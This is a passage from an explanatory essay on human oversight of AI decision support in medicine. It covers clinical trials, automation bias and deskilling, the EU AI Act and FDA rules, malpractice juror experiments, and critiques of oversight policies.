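Patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units. Specialist consultations took 9.4 minutes less in the unit with the tool, but this could be chance (p = 0.077). The developers had claimed larger effects in Ynetnews' *A New Era of Emergency Medicine* (2026), an article on the system's use at Rambam hospital in Haifa. They said it had cut the time needed to admit patients by an hour and the wait for specialist consultations by 25 minutes. The trial gives little support to either claim, though it doesn't directly contradict the first, because admission time is a different measure from total stay.

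According to Yesil, use of the tool fell from 68% to 30% over the study, and the odds that a doctor would open it fell by 28% with each additional hour on shift. At that rate, a doctor who opened it for 68% of patients at the start of a shift would open it for about 36% after four hours and 13% after eight.

Yesil attributes the decline in use to fatigue. That fits the decline within a shift but can't by itself explain a decline from one week to the next, because people rest between shifts. Later in a shift, doctors may also have had more patients waiting, or more patients whose problem they had already worked out. The doctors seem to have been selective about when they used the tool, since the odds of use were about three times as high for radiology consultations. A designer who wants to increase use needs to know which explanation is right, because removing a few clicks would help a tired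 doctor but not one who has already made the decision.

### What clinicians want to know

A suggestion can be appropriate without telling the doctor anything new, so a rating of 99 out of 100 is weak evidence that the tool is worth using. In *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalysed 2024 interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands and found a similar gap between what developers measure and what clinicians value. The experts concentrated on technical characteristics and performance figures, while the clinicians wanted to know how to use a result in their existing work and what to do about it. The clinicians also valued new insights that suited the patient's circumstances.

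For the stethoscope, an expert might supply the share of heart failure cases that the algorithm detects. But a general practitioner with a flagged patient needs to know which test to order and how soon, and that about one in three flagged patients has heart failure.

The clinicians' needs also varied with their roles and the clinical setting, so one standard information sheet is unlikely to suit everyone. They learned about a system partly by experimenting with it in their own work, which gave them practical expertise that technical documents don't provide. The study included 16 people from one country, so it can't show how common these views are. But it gives developers a reason to consult the people who will use a result before deciding how to present it.

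### Putting predictions where people already look

*Unremarkable AI* (Yang, Steinfeld and Zimmerman, 2019) describes a tool for teams deciding whether to implant a mechanical pump in a patient with a failing heart. Yang and colleagues had found in earlier fieldwork that these clinicians saw little need for AI help and faced many obstacles to using a computer when they made the decision. But the clinicians already met to discuss patients and used slides at those meetings, so the researchers designed the tool around that routine.

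The tool generated the slides automatically and placed a prediction of how the patient would fare unobtrusively among the other information. Staff didn't have to open a separate program or ask for the prediction, and the slides gave them a reason to use the tool even if the prediction didn't interest them. Colleagues also saw the prediction while they were discussing the case, when they could question it.

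The word "unremarkable" comes from earlier research on technology that matters to people's routines without demanding their attention. Yang and colleagues' field evaluation suggested that clinicians were more likely to come across and accept this form of support than a conventional tool. It did not measure whether the predictions improved decisions or helped patients. An unobtrusive prediction might also influence the meeting without anyone discussing it, much as the mention of diuretics influenced physicians treating sepsis. Designers therefore have to make the prediction easy to ignore when it isn't needed but noticeable enough to question.

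Later trials tested the broader idea of building AI into work that people already do. *The emerging role of artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiograms in healthcare*, a review, describes one completed in 2021 with 120 primary care teams and 22,641 patients. The patients were having electrocardiograms anyway, which record the heart's electrical activity, and an algorithm checked these recordings for signs of a weakly pumping heart. Doctors diagnosed the condition in 2.1% of patients with the AI's results and in 1.6% without them.

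This result is better than TRICORDER's, perhaps partly because the doctors had no extra examination to perform. Every patient in the comparison also had a recording for the algorithm to analyse, whereas few patients in the TRICORDER practices were examined with the device. The trials differ in too many other ways to show how much the fit with existing work contributed.

A tool can be built into the electronic record and still make little difference. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned clinical officers in 16 Kenyan facilities to use the record with or without help from a language model. Among 9,691 patients in 2025, the model's help did not significantly reduce treatment failures within 14 days. The trial raised no safety concerns, but any benefit was probably modest.

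*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026) reports an earlier review of 1,469 patient records from 16 Kenyan clinics. The AI's guidance on managing patients matched local guidelines in 99% of cases, but clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62%. Changes to the notes fully removed a risk in 118 cases, while the AI made harmful recommendations in 115. These results suggest that building the tool into the patient record may not be enough, because clinicians still have to recognise which advice to use.

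### When people stop practising

If clinicians keep using a tool, their own abilities may change. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a similar problem in industrial plants. Engineers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the operator to watch the system and take over when it fails. The operator then gets little practice running the plant by hand, but has to do it when something has gone wrong and the job is hardest.

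Watching for failures is difficult because people can't pay attention for long to a display where almost nothing happens. Bainbridge also warned that the first operators of an automated plant rely on skills they learned through years of manual work, and that the next generation won't have those skills. A midwife who worked for ten years before the clinic got its risk panel may handle a wrong label well, so a trial with midwives like her can't show how someone trained with the panel would handle one. The clinicians in the Welsh control centre have some protection against this problem because they spend most of their shifts treating patients in the field.

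People who have lost no skill can also perform badly when automation fails. Endsley and Kiris (1995) called this the out-of-the-loop performance problem and studied it with a navigation task. Participants made decisions with an expert system that automated different amounts of the work, then had to continue without it when it failed. Those who had relied on more automation understood the situation less well and took longer to decide after the failure.

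Endsley and Kiris thought participants most likely lost understanding because they had been following the system's decisions passively instead of working things out. Keeping people more involved reduced this loss. The experiment was too short for anyone to lose a long-established skill, so it supports Bainbridge's concern about taking over from automation but not her concern about skills fading without practice.

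In a 2025 study, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues tried to measure how AI affected 19 experienced doctors who performed colonoscopies. They examined records from four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system to highlight possible growths during the procedure but used it in only some examinations. They counted how often the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in examinations without AI.

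| Examinations | Number | Share in which doctors found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, in the three months before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, in the three months after | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, in the three months after | 734 | 25.3% |

The fall of six percentage points at examinations done without AI is unlikely to be chance (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). But the study compared two periods that differed in more than the AI's arrival. The total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been busier. The patients may also have differed in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for.

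The last row of the table shows that doctors found adenomas less often with AI than they had before the system arrived, although such systems usually increase detection. This is another reason for doubt, because something other than the loss of unaided skill may have lowered detection in all the later examinations. A convincing replication would randomly assign some doctors to work without AI for the whole period and compare them with doctors using AI over the same months.

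If AI did cause the fall, these doctors may have begun to search the image less actively because they were used to the system marking growths for them. This seems more likely than a lack of practice, since each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and together they still did nearly half of the later examinations without AI. A hospital that simply schedules some examinations without AI might therefore see the same decline.

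## Who has the final say and who answers for the decision

A doctor who has stopped searching the image for growths is still entitled to disagree with the AI, but she is less likely to notice a reason to. Formal authority to override is easy to provide. The clinic can give the midwife a button to reject any suggested test, but she may still not be able to tell which tests to reject.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) argues that a person oversees a system effectively only if she meets four conditions. She needs causal power, which is the ability to change what the system does or what follows from it, and epistemic access, which is enough knowledge of the situation. She also needs enough self-control to direct her own attention and actions, and fitting intentions, which means she wants to do the job properly. The button provides only some of the causal power. *Keeping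 an Eye on AI* (2026) adds that stepping in has practical drawbacks, such as effort, delay and damage to one's reputation.

### What a usable override needs

For the designer of an interface, these conditions lead to four requirements.

- Information that doesn't come from the AI. A midwife who knows only what the panel shows has no grounds for disagreeing with it. The full record and the woman's own account have to be as easy to consult as the label, preferably before it appears.

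- Enough time. If checking a label takes three minutes and the clinic allows one minute per label, she can check a third of them and has to accept or dismiss the rest without checking.

- A workable alternative. Dismissing the test should lead to other options, such as repeating a blood test in a month. Someone who can refuse an AI agent's approval request only by abandoning the whole task will be tempted to approve it. Herrmann (2024), in *Comparing Socio-technical Design Principles with Guidelines for Human-centered AI*, recommends letting people interrupt a process and control parts of it closely without ending all of it.

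- No penalty for disagreeing. If accepting a suggestion takes one click and dismissing it requires a typed explanation, the easier choice is to accept. A manager who ranks midwives by how often they follow the AI creates a stronger penalty. Developers do need to know why people dismiss suggestions, but they could ask for reasons in a small sample of cases, including some acceptances.

The designer of an interface only partly controls who has the final say and who answers for the decision. For example, a midwife's employer decides how many patients she sees and what happens to her if she is wrong, and a law that regulates only the software can't change either.

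### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 14 of the AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, which include many used for hiring and credit scoring, and most medical devices that contain AI. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires these systems to be designed with suitable interface tools so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The left column of the table summarizes what the overseer must be able to do. The Act doesn't prescribe particular features, so the right column suggests how a designer could provide each ability.

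| What the overseer must be able to do | What the clinic screen could show |
|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and can't do, and notice malfunctions | How often "low risk" labels have proved wrong at this clinic, with a warning if the rate rises |
| Stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on the output automatically or too much | How often she accepted labels that test results later contradicted |
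| Interpret the output correctly | The estimated risk and the threshold beside the label, such as "21%; high starts at 20%" |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Options to hide the panel, choose another test or cancel an order already placed |
| Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | A switch that turns off the panel, lists unfinished orders and leaves the record working |

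These measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, the Act requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, although the law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

The requirement about automation bias is the weakest of the five. A midwife may know that people tend to over-rely on AI and still not know which of today's labels is wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier also note in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that responsibility is divided unevenly between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. The provider has to make awareness of the bias possible, but over-reliance also depends on the deployer's staffing and routines.

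Article 14 doesn't mention the overseer's time or penalties for disagreeing. A court might decide that overseers need enough time to oversee a system "effectively", and another article requires deployers to give them the necessary training, authority and support. But a provider could build every feature in the table and sell the system to a clinic where no one has time to use them.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these requirements to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. The law firm Taylor Wessing explains in *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* that most medical devices with AI belong to the second group, including decision support software that needs an outside body's assessment. The clinic screen would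 therefore probably have until August 2028.

Systems already in use before the relevant date come under the requirements only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. A private clinic could therefore keep using an older, unchanged panel for years without the Act requiring any of these features.

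### The American test for clinical software

In the United States, a 2016 law exempts some decision support software from regulation as a medical device by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work from medical information, such as a diagnosis or a single laboratory result, and support a health professional's judgement without replacing it. The professional must also be able to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

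Software that fails any of these criteria can still be sold, but as a device under FDA oversight. An AI that reads brain scans is a device no matter how well its output is explained, and so is software that gives its recommendations to patients. The next table restates the agency's recommendations for independent review.

| What the FDA recommends | What the clinic screen could show |
|---|---|
| State the purpose, the intended users and the patients | "For midwives; not tested in twin pregnancies" |
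| Identify the inputs, and point out missing or unexpected values | The fields the model used, including "family history: not recorded" |
| Describe the method, the data and the validation results in plain language | Whom the developers tested the model on, and how accurate it was for women like this one |
| Explain how the logic applies to this patient | Her values beside the criteria in the clinical guideline |

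The entry about family history would have alerted the midwife that the model had no information about the sister's diabetes.

The guidance isn't binding, and it lets developers put much of this information in the labelling instead of on the screen. A midwife is unlikely to open a manual during an appointment, so whatever could change her decision belongs on the screen. The FDA also warns against information overload and suggests showing the most relevant facts first, with more detail available.

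One of the agency's examples is a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites, and its users have the time and training to assess the evidence. It fails despite the large dataset because users can't inspect the basis for its recommendations. It doesn't adequately disclose which inputs it considers, how the developers separated training and validation data, or which variables most influenced a recommendation.

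Whether the FDA enforces its device rules also depends on how urgent the situation is. The agency doesn't intend to enforce them against certain software that predicts future heart problems from facts such as weight, smoking and blood pressure, but the same software remains a regulated device if it predicts a problem within the next 24 hours. The agency reasons that people in urgent situations can't consider other information properly and so rely more on the software. The law firm Covington notes in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the FDA has moved this limit into the criterion about independent review but still hasn't defined "time-critical".

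That is a sensible place for it, since someone without time can't review anything. The larger weakness is that the test covers what a professional could check, while the experiments on explanations suggest that people often don't check. The FDA accepts that developers may sometimes need usability tests. A useful usability test would include some wrong recommendations and measure how many of them users catch.

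### How mock jurors judged a missed bleed

Legal liability also affects whether people use their power to disagree. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims* (*Nature Health*, March 2026), Bernstein and colleagues gave 282 people a hypothetical malpractice case. A 50-year-old arrived at an emergency department with sudden neurological symptoms. An AI correctly flagged the brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleeding. The patient then received a clot-dissolving drug, which is dangerous during a bleed, and suffered irreversible brain damage.

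The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of two versions. In one, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, the radiologist read it without the AI and then again with it. The miss and the injury were the same in both.

| How the radiologist read the scan | Participants who found against the radiologist |
|---|---|
| Once, after seeing the AI's result | 106 of 142 (74.7%) |
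| Before and after seeing the AI's result | 74 of 140 (52.9%) |

The 22-percentage-point difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0002). Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes jurors as almost 50% more likely to side with the patient after a single reading, but the increase calculated from these figures is 41%.

It is less clear why the second reading helped. Jurors may have thought that two readings showed more care than one. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests that a single reading may look like passive deference to the AI, but that explanation fits poorly because this radiologist had overruled the AI. The study can't separate the effect of looking twice from that of looking first without the AI.

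Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an earlier experiment by the same group, in which a radiologist's defence was weaker when the AI had detected what the radiologist missed. When both missed a bleed, about half of the participants sided with the patient, but a third did when they learned how often the AI's negative results were wrong.

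Together, the experiments suggest that overruling an AI that turns out to be right is legally risky. A radiologist therefore has a reason to go along with a flag she believes is wrong, particularly if a false alarm would lead only to another scan. An override button cannot remove that legal risk. The strength of the incentive is uncertain because neither set of results shows how jurors would treat someone who followed a wrong flag and harmed a patient. Real jurors would also hear expert witnesses and discuss the case with one another.

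Hospitals have a reason to record the radiologist's reading before the AI's result appears. Bernstein told AJMC (2026) that double reading would take longer but reduce liability when a radiologist misses something. The extra time could be modest if radiologists looked again only when they disagreed with the AI. If a second look takes three minutes, rereading 100 scans takes five hours, but rereading only ten on which they disagree takes half an hour. The scan showing the bleed in the jurors' case would have been reread under this approach. Mistakes that the radiologist and the AI both make would still be missed.

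A record of two readings also doesn't prove that both were careful. A radiologist in a hurry can enter "normal" after a glance, reveal the AI's result and still have the record that impressed the jurors. Even a careful first reading may not prevent a wrong diagnosis, since physicians in the heart-sound trial abandoned correct answers after seeing bad advice. A hospital that wants better diagnoses as well as a better legal defence would have to measure whether the second reading catches mistakes.

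### Blame without control

The jurors could judge only the radiologist, although the hospital may well be the one deciding whether staff read scans before the AI does. The hospital's choice could therefore change how much blame the radiologist gets. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described a more general version of this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a person who had little control over an automated system absorbs the blame for its failure, which protects the system and the organisations behind it.

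One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a control panel light led the operators to believe it had closed. The light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators made the accident worse by cutting back the emergency cooling water, and early accounts concentrated on their errors. They had the authority to act, but the interface misled them about what was happening.

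Elish's argument is based on case studies, so it can't show how often blame is misplaced. People near an automated system can also be negligent. The radiologist in the jurors' case had the scan and a correct warning, so he had more control than the operators did. A clearer moral crumple zone would be a midwife who gets a wrong "low risk" label with no risk figure, no list of missing inputs and one minute to decide. Her name is on the decision, but other people chose the threshold, the display and the length of the appointment.

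Records could help distribute blame more fairly. If the system stores what the midwife saw, which version of the model produced it and how many patients she had that hour, an investigator can judge what she could reasonably have done. Most audit logs are better at showing who clicked than at showing these circumstances. The same problem arises if an AI agent asks for approval and the log records the user's "yes" but not the vague description she approved.

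### Do oversight rules legitimise bad systems?

Ben Green argues that rules requiring human oversight can themselves do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do the oversight the policies expect of them. He argues that the policies therefore create a false sense of security, which makes it easier for agencies to adopt flawed algorithms and for agencies and vendors to avoid responsibility for them.

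Green would put the burden on the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public could then review and reject the plan.

The experimental evidence partly supports Green's first argument. People often follow wrong advice, and cognitive forcing reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. But people catch some mistakes, and catch more when they are good at the task, so the claim is too strong if it covers every kind of oversight. The second argument is harder to test, since that would require evidence that agencies adopted systems because a human reviewer made them seem acceptable. An oversight rule might also discourage adoption, since reviewers cost money.

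The American exemption comes close to what Green fears, because the possibility of human review helps to take software outside device regulation. The FDA limits the danger by excluding image analysis and urgent decisions from the exemption. The AI Act is less vulnerable to this criticism because it requires human oversight in addition to other duties, so a provider can't legally excuse an inaccurate system by pointing to the person who supervises it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists risk management, data governance, accuracy and robustness among these other duties.

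Defenders of human review can also reply that it serves purposes besides accuracy. Suppose an agency's algorithm stops a woman's benefits because the record includes a job she has lost. She needs someone to listen to her, look at the dismissal letter and restore the payments. She may also want an official to give her reasons she can challenge. These forms of contestability matter even if human reviewers make as many mistakes overall as the algorithm. Review can also provide accountability, because an official has to defend the decision. EU data protection law reflects this idea by giving people a right to human intervention in some fully automated decisions.

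This reply is persuasive, but it supports a different arrangement from the one Green criticises most. The woman needs a reviewer she can reach after the decision, who has time, new information and the power to change the result. An official who approves hundreds of recommendations a day before anyone has complained gives her none of that. To make decisions contestable, the designer therefore has to provide a screen for the person affected as well as one for the professional. It would show her that an algorithm contributed to the decision and which facts the algorithm used, and let her correct those facts or ask for a review.

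Accountability requires the person who answers for a decision to have had some control over it. If an official needs a supervisor's permission to depart from the algorithm's recommendation, the supervisor or the agency should have to defend the result, and the screen should show their name instead of the official's.
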